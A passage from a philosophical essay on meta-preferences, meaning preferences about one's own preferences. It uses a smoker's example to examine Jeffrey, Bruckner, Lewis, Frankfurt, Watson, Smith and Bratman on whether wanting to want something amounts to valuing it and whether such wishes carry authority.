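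Oddly, if the chance that he prefers smoking is 90% rather than 95%, the model gives smoking a score of about 4.95 and abstaining 5.00, so he now prefers to abstain, even though his scores for the four worlds haven't changed. Abstaining would be a sign that he doesn't want to smoke, which he would welcome, and with the new probabilities this good news is enough to make abstaining score higher. If preferring smoking just means giving it the higher desirability, a man who is 90% sure that he prefers smoking is mistaken. Jeffrey's formula measures how welcome the news of an action would be, which isn't always a good guide to whether to do it. This is a problem for the theory of choice rather than for the idea that preferences can be objects of preference, but it suggests caution about calculating what someone wants from his guesses about what he wants.

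### What a meta-preference gives a person reason to do

If a meta-preference is an ordinary preference, it should affect action as other preferences do. Ji cites a 2011 paper by the philosopher Donald Bruckner on instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends. Bruckner thinks second-order preferences belong in the same ordering as all the others, and that they matter only to actions that change or preserve a preference. He rejects the view that they override first-order preferences, and also the weaker view that they give extra weight to the first-order preferences a person would like to have.

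Suppose a woman prefers beef to fish but mildly wishes she preferred fish. If she orders fish tonight, she gets a meal she likes less, and her wish remains unsatisfied unless eating fish helps her acquire the taste. A rule that meta-preferences always override first-order preferences would still require her to order the fish. Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change has to take meta-preferences into account, but they say a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference.

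When the smoker craves a cigarette, smoking it scores 5 and refusing it scores 2. Taking a pill that made him prefer abstaining would raise his prospects from 4.7 to 7.3. He can reasonably take the pill and still smoke until it works.

With an addictive drug, though, few actions leave preferences unchanged. Suppose the scores are daily and add up over time, and that refusing today's cigarettes permanently raises the chance that he prefers abstaining by one percentage point. Refusing lowers his score by 3 today but raises it by 0.01 × 2.6 = 0.026 on each later day, which makes up the loss in about 115 days. His wish to prefer abstaining would then give him a reason to refuse today. Bruckner's view allows for this, so it leaves meta-preferences more influence than it first appears to.

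It denies that meta-preferences have any special standing. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting not to want such things, and concluding that he ought to get rid of the second desire because it was spoiling his fun. In this case, the considered judgement goes against the meta-preference. Bruckner therefore distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a reflective judgement about which preferences are worth having. Letting meta-preferences override first-order preferences may seem attractive largely because, in examples such as the smoker's, the person has both.

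### How anyone could tell

Watching the smoker light a cigarette doesn't show an observer whether he wishes he didn't want it. Sen thought that observed choices reveal at most ranking C, and that we have to rely on introspection and on what people say to learn the other rankings.

Hirschman's test, mentioned earlier, was meant to provide firmer evidence. If someone's meta-preferences always agree with her choices, they explain nothing beyond what her ordinary preferences explain. If they never agree, one may doubt that she has them. So the evidence has to come from people whose choices change, such as a man who stops smoking after years of saying he wished he didn't smoke.

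This test is sensible, but it is too strict if we apply it only to the choice between smoking and not smoking. A man who never manages to quit may still have paid to attend three clinics and bought nicotine gum. In Jeffrey's terms, he has repeatedly chosen the option that gave him a better chance of having different preferences, so his failure to quit does not show that he never wanted them.

A struggle followed by a change doesn't prove that someone had a meta-preference either. Ji reports an argument by the philosopher Alfred Mele about someone who resists a piece of cake. She may want to eat it and also want to lose weight, which are both first-order desires. She can settle on a compromise between them without having any opinion about which desires to have.

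Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, shows how much a second motive weakens the inference from choice. In Samuelson's theory, an observer who sees a person choose x over y can conclude that the person does not prefer y. Silva-Leander gives the person two rankings, one from self-centred motives, including sympathy, and one from reasoned motives such as moral principle. Each ranking may favour x, favour y or place the two equally, which makes nine combinations. Under the simple decision rule that Silva-Leander uses as an example, the person chooses x alone in three of them, when both rankings favour x or when one does and the other places the two equally. An observer who sees this choice can conclude that neither ranking favours y, but cannot tell whether the person acted from self-interest, principle or both. Without further information, Silva-Leander treats the two motives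 as equally probable.

The rule generously assumes that she chooses both options whenever the two rankings conflict, so a clear choice always means there was no conflict. But the smoker's choices are clear even though he is in conflict. Silva-Leander also uses "meta-preference" for a ranking of x and y themselves that members of a group share when they consider their common interest. That is a second first-order ranking, and the smoker's private wish for a different craving would not count as a meta-preference in this sense.

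Ji makes a similar complaint about Sen and Hirschman, and looks for evidence in how people react to the options they turn down. In Ji's model, the value of choosing x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v scores each option by the ranking the person thinks ideal, and r(A) is a reference option from the menu, against which she judges her choice. If the menu never changes, v(r(A)) is a constant and the formula only ranks outcomes, so her second-order preference can't be told apart from a first-order one without changing the menu.

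Let v be 3 for abstaining and 1 for smoking. Suppose a man measures himself against the worst available option. If he abstains with a packet on the table, he scores 3 − 1 = 2. If there are no cigarettes in the house, he scores 3 − 3 = 0, because he has turned nothing down. He is proud of refusing and might keep the packet there on purpose. Another man measures himself against the best option. With the packet on the table, he scores 0 if he abstains and 1 − 3 = −2 if he smokes, so he can feel guilt but never pride, and he would do well to throw the packet away. Both men have the same ideal, and someone who watched only whether they smoke would miss the difference between them.

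These scores leave out how much the men enjoy smoking. Ji adds enjoyment in a later version of the model, but this makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a man may throw the packet away just because he expects to enjoy the cigarettes and regret them later. Ji therefore suggests a game in which a dictator divides money with a recipient. The recipient picks the dictator from several candidates after seeing what each chose in earlier games, and from which options. He cares only about money, but to get it he has to rank the candidates' preferences. A candidate who chose a fair split when a selfish one was available is a better prospect than one who chose it with no alternative. The recipient's choice would make a ranking of preferences observable, but they would be other people's preferences, and he would want them only as a means to money.

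In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk on how an AI system might learn and respect people's meta-preferences, Steiner doubts that there is one definite thing to detect. Saying that a smoker wants to quit could mean that he would take a pill that stopped him smoking, that he has certain feelings and talks in certain ways, or that, if he could edit the code of an AI system learning his preferences, he would stop it counting smoking as a real one. Steiner thinks these have a pattern in common but no shared essence, and takes the same view of preferences generally. They are a pattern that people use to predict and describe one another, rather than something stored in the brain.

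The signs can easily conflict. A man may complain about his smoking to everyone he meets but not take the pill. Another may never mention his smoking but take the pill at once. A third may refuse to give up cigarettes but not want a machine to buy them for him. Someone who defines meta-preferences by what people would do to change themselves will say that only the second man clearly has one, while someone who goes by feelings will pick the first. They may not disagree about any further fact, but the disagreement matters in practice, because an AI system that helped the first man quit would be acting on his words against his choice.

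Steiner's other difficulty is that acting on a meta-preference can change it. Someone who sets out to become more empathetic may, once she is, want further changes she would not have wanted before. Steiner compares this to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, meaning that the person is still recognisably herself and perhaps a little more consistent, or it may run out to the ocean, meaning that people who started out very different all end up alike. The comparison assumes that people change in small steps, but Steiner admits that they may also change in sudden jumps, which would undermine the idea that nearby end points are good and distant ones bad.

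## The argument that valuing is wanting to want

David Lewis's idea that valuing something is wanting to want it fits the smoker well. Most of the examples that make the idea attractive come from Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about a different subject.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares three people with the same drug addiction. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to give it up, and he wants to act on the second desire. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his addiction, and if the craving weakened he would try to restore it.

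Frankfurt used these cases to explain free will and what makes someone a person. On his account, a person has second-order volitions, while young children and non-human animals are wantons. Someone has free will if he is "free to want what he wants to want" (quoted in Sider, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*). The unwilling addict doesn't have free will in this sense. Neither does the willing addict, as Scanlon explains, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. But he still takes the drug freely and is morally responsible for taking it.

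It also seems natural to say that the willing addict values the drug, that the unwilling addict doesn't, and that the wanton has cravings but no values. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe a "hierarchical account" that turns this into a general rule. A person values the object of a desire if she wants that desire to move her to act and doesn't reject this wish at a still higher level. They reject the account and note that Frankfurt himself argued against using his ideas to explain valuing.

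### Lewis's definition

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis made the connection with value explicit. He proposed that a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This leaves five things to specify: what valuing is, which category of things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is a necessary truth.

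As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions in his theory are those of imaginative acquaintance. A city dweller who wants to want a quiet life in a village may have pictured only the summer evenings, and he might lose that wish if he vividly imagined February there. Who counts as "we" in the theory depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and at the extreme a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

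Lewis's theory distinguishes valuing, which is an attitude a person has now, from being a value, which depends on the attitude people would have if they imagined the thing fully. Someone can therefore be wrong about what is a value. Lewis still called the theory subjective, and admitted that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people's dispositions had been different.

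The argument also needs to specify what a person wants to want. Nolan discusses two 1991 letters in which Lewis distinguished wanting to have a quality oneself from wanting it to be widespread. An honest man may want to want to be honest, or he may want to want more honesty in the world. These two desires could conflict if one lie from him would keep ten other people truthful. Lewis thought that keeping one's hands clean was just another quality a person could pursue for himself or promote in the world.

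Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis's definition captures the ordinary concept of value. Lewis had argued that people who investigate values never consider whether something might be a value though we aren't disposed to value it, or might not be a value though we are. He thought his theory explained this, because it rules out both possibilities. Svavarsdóttir's counterexample is someone who cares about keeping her surroundings spotless but doubts that this is of great value. If she also wishes she were less fussy, Lewis can say that she doesn't value a spotless home. The case is harder for him if she is content to be fussy, because he must then say that her doubt is a mistake or that her contentment would not survive ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir concludes that his theory may work better as a proposal for reforming the concept than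 as an analysis of it.

### The wish and what it endorses

The claim that only meta-preferences are values can mean either that a person's values are his second-order desires or that they are the things he wants to want. The honest man's values would include his wish to want honesty on the first reading, and honesty itself on the second. If asked to list his values, he would say "honesty", and he might be puzzled to hear that he had been talking about his own desires.

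Lewis's account gives the sensible result that the man values honesty and that his valuing consists in wanting to want it. He does not value this second-order desire itself unless he also wants to want to have it, which is possible but a little unusual.

Lewis and the hierarchical account still disagree about whether a person must already desire something to value it. Suppose on a bad day the smoker has no desire to abstain and only wishes he had one. Lewis would say that he values abstaining. On the hierarchical account he doesn't, because he has no desire to abstain that he could endorse. Lewis's verdict fits the way people speak of values they haven't lived up to. The other verdict will appeal to anyone who thinks a person's values must already have some influence on what he does.

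### The argument in premises

The case for Lewis's account of valuing goes roughly like this:

1. A person can desire something without valuing it.
2. Valuing something moves a person towards it, so valuing isn't merely a belief.
3. A person can desire something without desiring to desire it, and a desire to desire is itself a desire, so it moves people.
4. Therefore, to value something is to desire to desire it.

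Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because some other attitude might also meet both conditions. Sayre-McCord and Smith's candidate, a desire together with a belief that its object is good, appears to do so. The argument therefore also needs reasons to reject rival candidates, and each of its premises is open to question.

**Desiring without valuing.** The smoker is the usual evidence for the first premise. An identity theorist can reply that the smoker does value cigarettes, but less than he values quitting. This is partly right, since people with an addiction may value the drug's pleasure without valuing the life that goes with it. But the unwilling addict may see nothing good in the drug, and it would be odd to insist that he values it slightly.

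Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, raises a different worry about such examples. In the familiar case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, she has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug and she wants to fit in. If people went by which desire she rejects, they should say that the aversion isn't part of her true self, but they tend to say that it is. In a third case, Sandra is a student who has a passion for one subject but always concludes, on reflection, that she ought to concentrate on another. Most people identify her true self with the passion. Knobe explains the heroin cases by proposing that people take a person's true self to be whatever draws her towards the good.

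These results don't refute the first premise, because they concern the true self, and someone might think that the student's passion is more truly hers while agreeing that she values the other subject. They do suggest that heroin is a poor example, because a reader who agrees that the addict doesn't value it may be reacting to the drug and not to the addict's wish not to want it. A man who follows football scores compulsively and wishes he didn't care about them is a fairer test. It still seems right that he doesn't value knowing the scores, though this is less obvious than with heroin.

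The second premise has to allow for people whose values temporarily fail to motivate them. The philosopher Michael Stocker pointed out that someone in despair, or merely exhausted, may see all the good to be done and have no will to do any of it. Michael Smith quotes this in his contribution to the 1989 symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, and concludes that a person who judges something desirable is either motivated to pursue it or irrational. He argues that people deliberate in order to act, and that deliberation could not end in action if someone could rationally conclude that an option was desirable and then think "so what?"

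This supports the first half of the premise, but Smith rejects the second half. He thinks the judgement is a belief, and that rational people want what they believe is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers go further and hold that judging something good can lead to action without any prior desire.

Lewis's argument against beliefs of this kind can be shown with a simplified example. Suppose that the strength of a man's desire to abstain always equals his confidence that abstaining is good, and that both start at 50%. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that he will abstain, and that this is independent of whether abstaining is good. That makes four possibilities, each with a probability of 25%. A reliable friend then tells him only that he will abstain or abstaining is good, or both. This rules out the possibility that he smokes and abstaining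 isn't good. Abstaining is good in two of the three equally likely possibilities that remain, so his confidence rises to 67%. But on Richard Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of abstaining is an average over the worlds in which he abstains, and the friend has ruled out none of those. His desire therefore stays at 50% and no longer equals his confidence.

*Absolute value as belief* (2010) credits Ruth Weintraub with showing that no sensible opponent would accept Lewis's way of putting the view. An opponent could say that the desire should match the man's confidence that abstaining is good on the assumption that he abstains. In the example, that confidence is 50% both before and after the friend speaks. So Lewis's argument doesn't settle whether a belief can move people. Even if valuing always involves a desire, a belief might still be part of it.

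The third premise has a gap, although it looks the safest. Valuing abstinence ought to move the smoker to refuse the cigarette in his hand. But if Bruckner is right about second-order preferences, wanting to want to abstain gives him a reason to refuse only if refusing helps to change what he wants.

Nolan's description of the link in Lewis's theory makes the gap clear. If we don't desire what is valuable for us, we at least want to desire it, and when our desires are as we want them to be, we pursue it. In such cases, though, the first-order desire produces the action. Frankfurt's second-order volitions narrow the gap somewhat, because a man who wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does tonight has a reason to help it do so. But they don't narrow it for a smoker who has no desire to abstain.

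### Wanting to want without valuing

Frankfurt's paper contains a case in which someone wants to want a thing and plainly doesn't value it. A physician who treats addicts thinks he would understand his patients better if he knew what their craving felt like. Like the novelist who wants to feel tempted to steal, he wants the desire without wanting to act on it. The formula as it stands wrongly implies that he values the drug.

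Requiring a second-order volition rules out the physician's case, because he doesn't want the craving to move him, but it doesn't rule out cases of bribery. Suppose a rich eccentric offers a woman a million dollars if, by next month, she really wants to collect bottle tops and acts on the desire. She may well want to have and act on this desire, but she doesn't value bottle tops. The money gives her a reason to want the desire, but no reason to want the bottle tops themselves.

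The obvious repair is to count a desire to desire something only if the person does not want that desire as a means to something else. This excludes the bribed woman, who wants to want bottle tops in order to get the money, and the physician, who wants his desire in order to gain understanding. Requiring only that the desire she wants to have be a desire for bottle tops for their own sake would not exclude her, because the eccentric could make that a condition of payment.

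The test also excludes people who seem to value something. A man notices that he has stopped caring about famine victims, and wants to care again. His reason is that people are starving and he would give more if he cared. He wants to care as a means to helping them, so the test implies that he doesn't value their welfare.

A defender could say that valuing depends on where the wish comes from. The man's wish comes from the plight of the people he wants to care about, while nothing about bottle tops prompts the woman's. That is surely the relevant difference, but it is awkward for the theory. If the man is already somewhat concerned for the victims, this concern explains his wish and looks like a better candidate for his valuing than the wish does. If he isn't concerned and only believes that their suffering matters, that belief distinguishes him from the woman, and the argument set out in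 premises was meant to avoid relying on beliefs about value.

Sayre-McCord and Smith give another case that doesn't depend on ulterior motives. Imagine someone who has a desire and wants it to be effective, but thinks that the desire, the wish for it to be effective, or both would not survive experience, information and reflection. She might want her ambition to win out over her laziness, but be convinced that this wish is left over from her father's nagging and would vanish if she thought about it for an afternoon. Sayre-McCord and Smith don't find it credible that she values what the ambition is for. Her situation is at least unstable, and many people would describe her as someone who hasn't yet shaken off her father's values. Lewis could partly accommodate this case by saying that she values success but that success is not a value for her, because she wouldn't value it under ideal conditions.

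### Valuing without wanting to want

The mother is a counterexample in the other direction. If valuing her child required wanting to love him, she wouldn't value him until she had formed that want, but she already does.

A defender can answer that the wish need not be conscious, or that a disposition to form it is enough. The mother would refuse in horror a pill that would end her love for her child. But the pistachio eater would probably also refuse a pill that ended her liking for pistachio, since she would lose a pleasure and gain nothing. If refusing were enough, pistachio would be one of her values. The difference between the two women shows when the pills' side effects are removed. If the pill gave the pistachio eater an equal pleasure in vanilla, she would no longer care whether she took it. The mother would still refuse hers even if an excellent foster parent would love and look after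 the child just as well.

This is the best defence of the meta-preference view against the charge that it leaves out love, and it identifies something that tastes usually lack. But it does not show that the mother's valuing her child consists in her wish to go on loving him. She would refuse the pill because she loves him, so her love seems to explain the wish. If so, she already valued him before she considered the pill.

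Young children are a harder case to dismiss than animals. A defender of the view can say that a dog waiting at the door wants its owner back but doesn't value anything, and few people will object, since hardly anyone speaks of a dog's values. But a four-year-old who is devoted to her baby brother shares her food with him, is proud when he laughs at her jokes and cries when he is in hospital. If she has no desires about her desires, Frankfurt would count her as a wanton, and on Lewis's account she doesn't value her brother. By nine she has begun to reflect on what sort of sister she wants to be, and on Lewis's account she now values him. Something has changed, but it is strange to say that she didn't value him before.

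Adults can also value things without having any view about their desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that a person can value actions, outcomes or objects without any higher-order attitude, though they expect that most people will in time become aware of their desires and come to value some of those too. A farmer might devote his life to his land, think it worth the trouble, and have no interest in what he wants to want. On the hierarchical account, he values nothing until he forms desires about his own desires.

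People can care about something while wishing they didn't. Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him makes things worse. They think Huck acts freely, because he is responding to the humanity he shares with Jim, but against his own views about value. If Huck also wishes he didn't want to help, Lewis has to say that Huck doesn't value Jim's freedom. Readers who think Huck values it more than anyone else in the book does will take this as a counterexample to Lewis's account. But the case counts equally against Sayre-McCord and Smith's own account, since Huck doesn't believe that helping Jim is good.

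### Certainty, importance and stability

The counterexamples so far concern particular people. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith raises the more general problem that a desire to desire may have too little structure to serve as an evaluative judgement. A person can be more or less certain that something is good, can think it more or less important, and can hold the judgement more or less stably as she learns and reflects. Smith's target is non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express desires or similar attitudes instead of beliefs. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord remark in *Metaethical Implications* that this variation is no problem for those who think value judgements are beliefs. A belief that something is very good can be firm or tentative, whereas a desire can vary only in its strength and in how stable that strength is.

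Wanting to want seems to help because it adds a second strength. The strength of the second-order desire could represent certainty, and the strength of the desire the person wants to have could represent importance. Smith objects that this assignment is arbitrary, since one could just as well reverse it. He also thinks it gets motivation wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A woman is choosing between a family-run café that serves only meat and a chain restaurant with a lentil dish. She is 90% sure that supporting local cafés is good, but thinks it matters little, say 2 on some scale. She is only 20% sure that avoiding meat is good, but thinks that if it is, it matters a great deal, say 20. If certainty should be multiplied by importance, the café scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the lentils score 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she should have the lentils. If she were only 5% sure that avoiding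 meat is good, the lentils would score 1 and she should go to the café.

Now suppose that her judgements are desires to desire, with strengths that represent certainty. Her desire to want to support the café has a strength of 0.9, and her desire to want to avoid meat has a strength of 0.2. The numbers 2 and 20 describe the desires she would like to have. She may not have them, and a desire she only wants to have can't move her. She therefore chooses the café, however much she thinks is at stake over meat. If the strengths represent importance instead, they are 2 and 20, and she chooses the lentils however unsure she is.

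One response is to use the strengths of both desires. If she already desires to avoid meat, the strength of that desire can represent importance, while the strength of a separate desire to act on it represents certainty, and the two desires can jointly motivate her. A defender can reply to the charge of arbitrariness that an assignment isn't arbitrary if the theory as a whole is well enough supported. But this version requires a person to have the first-order desire already, so it won't work for a smoker who values abstaining but has no desire to abstain.

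Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, instead refines the second-order view. He proposes that to judge that one ought to do something is to desire to desire it, on the ground that an improved version of oneself, for example one better informed and cleverer, would want one to desire it. The woman's certainty is then her confidence about what her improved self would want. Importance can be either how strongly her improved self would want her to avoid meat, or how strong a desire to avoid it her improved self would want her to have. Lenman illustrates the difference with the desire for bodily pleasures, which someone might think it very important to have, since a person without it would be barely human, while also thinking that it should be moderate. How much the woman cares about following her improved self's wishes is a separate matter, and if she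 cares little she may be weak-willed. Lenman claims only that this proposal would meet the challenge, not that it is true.

Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, does not appeal to second-order desires. On this account, to judge an action desirable is to favour whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend, and to believe that this adviser would recommend the action. People may disagree about whether the ideal adviser is fully informed, altruistic or obedient to God, and favouring one kind of adviser over another is not a belief. A person's certainty that an action is desirable is her confidence that the adviser would recommend it. This leaves no room for uncertainty about which adviser to favour. Ridge doubts that common sense recognises such uncertainty, but religious believers do sometimes wonder whether God's commands are the right guide.

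Others have looked for the missing structure in the attitudes themselves. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, starts from Spinoza's remark that a person can love and hate the same thing, and that this vacillation is to the emotions what doubt is to the imagination. Ambivalence might then take the place of uncertainty. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some forms of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge, including any form that has a chance of solving the older Frege–Geach problem. That problem is to explain what "stealing is wrong" means in a sentence such as "if stealing is wrong, so is fraud", where the speaker isn't condemning anything.

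So Smith has not shown that desires can't account for certainty and importance. But Lenman's and Ridge's replies both succeed by adding a belief about what some better-placed judge would want, and that belief accounts for certainty. Neither reply supports the simple claim that judging something valuable is wanting to want it.

Lewis never made that claim. On his theory, to want to want something is to value it, while to judge that it is a value is to believe that we would value it under ideal conditions. The woman in the example can therefore be 20% sure that avoiding meat is a value, just as she can be 20% sure that it will rain. Importance is less straightforward, because it could depend on how strongly she would want to have the desire or on how strong she would want the desire to be. Lenman's remarks about bodily pleasures suggest that people sometimes mean one and sometimes the other.

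## Why a preference about preferences should have authority

Suppose the smoker really wishes he didn't want cigarettes. Most people would say that the wish, rather than the craving, shows what he wants. This gives the wish a kind of authority, which implies that a friend who hides the smoker's cigarettes at his request is on his side, even if he later begs for them back.

The idea is appealing partly because of how such wishes arise. In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) describes people as able to observe their own feelings "from a distance" while still having them. Someone who does this may approve or disapprove of what he notices, and may want to remain that sort of person or to change. Frankfurt calls the resulting desires "supervisory". Calling them that doesn't show that they outrank other desires, even though a supervisor normally outranks the people he supervises. People also step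 back from a feeling and misjudge it, out of fear or snobbery, for example.

### More desires of the same kind

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose the smoker's craving has a strength of 6, his desire to abstain has a strength of 4, and his second-order desire for the desire to abstain to win has a strength of 3. If we add the 3 to the 4, abstaining wins by 7 to 6, but only because the combined desires are stronger, and a craving of strength 8 would beat them. If the second-order desire should prevail however weak it is, someone has to explain why being second-order gives it that authority.

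Watson asks whether a person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines a man who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. If he doesn't care which wish wins, we can't tell from either one where he stands. If he cares but can't decide between them, he is no better off. Frankfurt himself wrote in 1971 that a severe enough conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person".

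This leads to a regress. If a desire needs approval from a higher level before it has authority, the smoker's wish needs a third-order desire to approve it, which needs a fourth-order desire, and so on. Nobody has infinitely many desires. Even an endless series wouldn't help, since each desire would only pass on authority it had received from the one above. And if some desire can have authority without approval from above, it isn't clear why the craving can't.

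Frankfurt saw the difficulty, but he thought that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep most people from forming desires at many higher levels, and that they can stop without being arbitrary. When someone identifies himself decisively with one of his desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson calls this reply either lame or an admission of defeat. If "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go on asking, he stops arbitrarily. If the commitment itself gives a desire its authority, the levels are unnecessary, because a smoker can commit himself to giving up smoking without first forming a view about his desires.

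Watson thinks people usually begin by asking which actions are worth doing, and they often ask this about things they have had no desire to do. Suppose a woman who has no wish to see her estranged brother learns that he is ill and concludes that she ought to visit him. She now wants to go because he is ill, and for the same reason she wants this desire to overcome her reluctance. The second of these wants is a second-order volition, but she formed it last, and it would be odd to say she didn't value her brother's comfort until then.

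One can accept this point without accepting Watson's account of valuing, which holds that valuing something partly means thinking it good. But Watson offers the point only as a description of what generally happens, and there may be exceptions. A man who discovers in therapy that he envies his sister may well start from the envy and only later ask what he should do about it.

### Implanted wishes

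Suppose a surgeon secretly alters a cellist's brain while she is under anaesthetic. She wakes up loving music as much as before, but now wishes she didn't, and wishes she were motivated instead by her ambition to get promoted at the bank. She has no higher-order objection to this wish. Her desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, so the hierarchical account implies that she no longer values music. Most people would say instead that the wish the surgeon implanted is not her own.

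If the surgeon had given her a craving for gin, the hierarchical account would have produced the expected answer, because she could have rejected the craving. But the account has no way to discount an implanted preference about her cravings.

A defender can reply that everyone's wishes have causes they didn't choose. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, reports that Frankfurt did not think people could create their own characters, but thought they could take responsibility for the traits they have by identifying with them. On this view, once the cellist embraces her new wish, her values have changed, however wrong it was to change them. The position is consistent, but it implies that friends who try to restore her old attitudes are acting against her values, much like people who press drinks on a recovering alcoholic.

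### Taught shame

Upbringing can have a similar effect. A man is attracted to other men, but his church taught him as a boy to find this disgusting. He wishes he didn't have the attraction and wants never to act on it. Yet he is cheerful and considerate when he is with the man he loves, and bitter when he stays away. His first-order desire seems a better guide to what matters to him than his second-order desire to be rid of it.

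Watson discusses a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who sees some good in sex but more in abstinence, this man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Watson uses the example to show that people can desire what they do not value at all. He also points out that they can disown the demands of their upbringing as fully as they disown an appetite. Someone may see no reason to stay married and still be averse to divorce, and may even call it "wicked" and feel guilty about it. Watson denies that such a person values staying married.

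This helps if the man no longer believes what his church taught him and feels ashamed only out of habit, because his judgement then agrees with his attraction. If he still believes the teaching, he both judges the attraction wrong and wishes he didn't have it, and Watson's objection to the hierarchy gives no reason to side with the attraction.

Some philosophers think that an attitude can belong to a person even if they condemn it. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter to him, but who has to remind himself to consider them whenever he makes plans. She may appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that it weren't necessary. Scanlon concludes that it would be odd to treat the husband's spontaneous reactions as not fully his own. Sayre-McCord and Smith make a harsher point about an alcoholic who wants her desire to drink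 to have no effect. They argue that the desire may still be central to who she is, and that disowning it would be disingenuous.

But a desire, such as an alcoholic's craving, can be fully a person's own without being a good guide to what she should do or what others should help her do. So these cases weaken the claim that the higher-order desire represents the real person, but they don't show that the first-order desire should prevail.

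The verdict on the ashamed man also depends partly on the reader's view that his attraction is harmless, just as verdicts about heroin addicts depend partly on what people think of heroin. If he instead enjoyed tormenting animals and wished he didn't, hardly anyone would side with his first-order desire, even if his parents had taught him to be ashamed of it just as harshly. The desires in the two cases have the same structure and the shame has the same kind of history, so neither the level of a wish nor its origin in childhood training can explain why the verdicts differ.

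### Frankfurt's later answers

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being of a higher order. He also called his earlier talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure", as Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016). But he thought it needn't be arbitrary to stop seeking endorsement at ever higher levels, and compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures can check the total, then check the check, and so on for ever. It isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she has no doubt left and believes that further accurate checks would confirm the answer. Frankfurt thought a person could endorse a desire in the same way, and so make it fully their own.

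Checking a sum repeatedly gives us reason to trust it because a sum can be correct, and checking makes it likely that it is. If a desire can also be right about something, its authority comes from being right. Otherwise, a person's lack of doubt about the desire is just a fact about their state of mind, which a surgeon or a strict church could also have produced.

Endorsing one desire over another can also harm a person. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but notices a jealous wish to injure him. By siding with the first desire, he makes the jealousy external to himself. Peeters suspects that such a man may simply want to look like a good loser. The philosopher David Velleman raised a related objection with Freud's "Rat Man", a patient who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the patient became ill because he tried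 to disown his hatred, which is the treatment Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas identification does not. That is a fair answer about repression, but the man who sides with his shame against his attraction may be fully conscious of both and still harm himself.

Rostbøll also mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's objection that people sometimes make decisions they don't identify with, so identification can't consist in making a decision. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction instead of decisions. A person is wholehearted about a desire if he is satisfied that it, rather than conflicting desires, should be among the things that move him. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* puts it, an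 absence of "restlessness or resistance". It does not require a further judgement or choice.

This stops the regress, because the series ends with the absence of an attitude, which doesn't itself need endorsing. Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt's solution makes the free person look very much like the wanton, who also has no interest in changing what moves him. A defender can reply that the satisfied person still has a higher-order desire, with which he is satisfied, and the wanton has none. But satisfaction can come from exhaustion, or from having no alternative. A woman who has known only one way of life may have no wish to change her belief that wives shouldn't want careers. Rostbøll argues that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but isn't sufficient, because we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

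Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's interests shifted over 25 years, from the conditions for holding people responsible towards an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness is more plausible as part of such an ideal than as a source of authority. Someone who wholeheartedly despises a harmless side of himself has less inner conflict than someone who is torn about it, but he isn't obviously a better judge of whether that side deserves contempt.

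Frankfurt still required a higher-order desire, but he added satisfaction as a second requirement. It is hard to see what the higher-order desire then contributes. The mother in the earlier examples has no inclination to change her love for her child, and she may never have formed a desire about it. Her love seems to reflect her own point of view at least as well as the smoker's wish reflects his.

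### Bratman's policies

Bratman agrees with Watson about desires, and looks for a different attitude to put at the top of the hierarchy. In *Valuing and the Will* and other essays, he proposes what he calls self-governing policies. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Structures of Agency*, which collects these essays, describes these policies as general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating. The smoker might have a policy of giving no weight to the pleasure of a cigarette when he decides whether to leave a meeting early.

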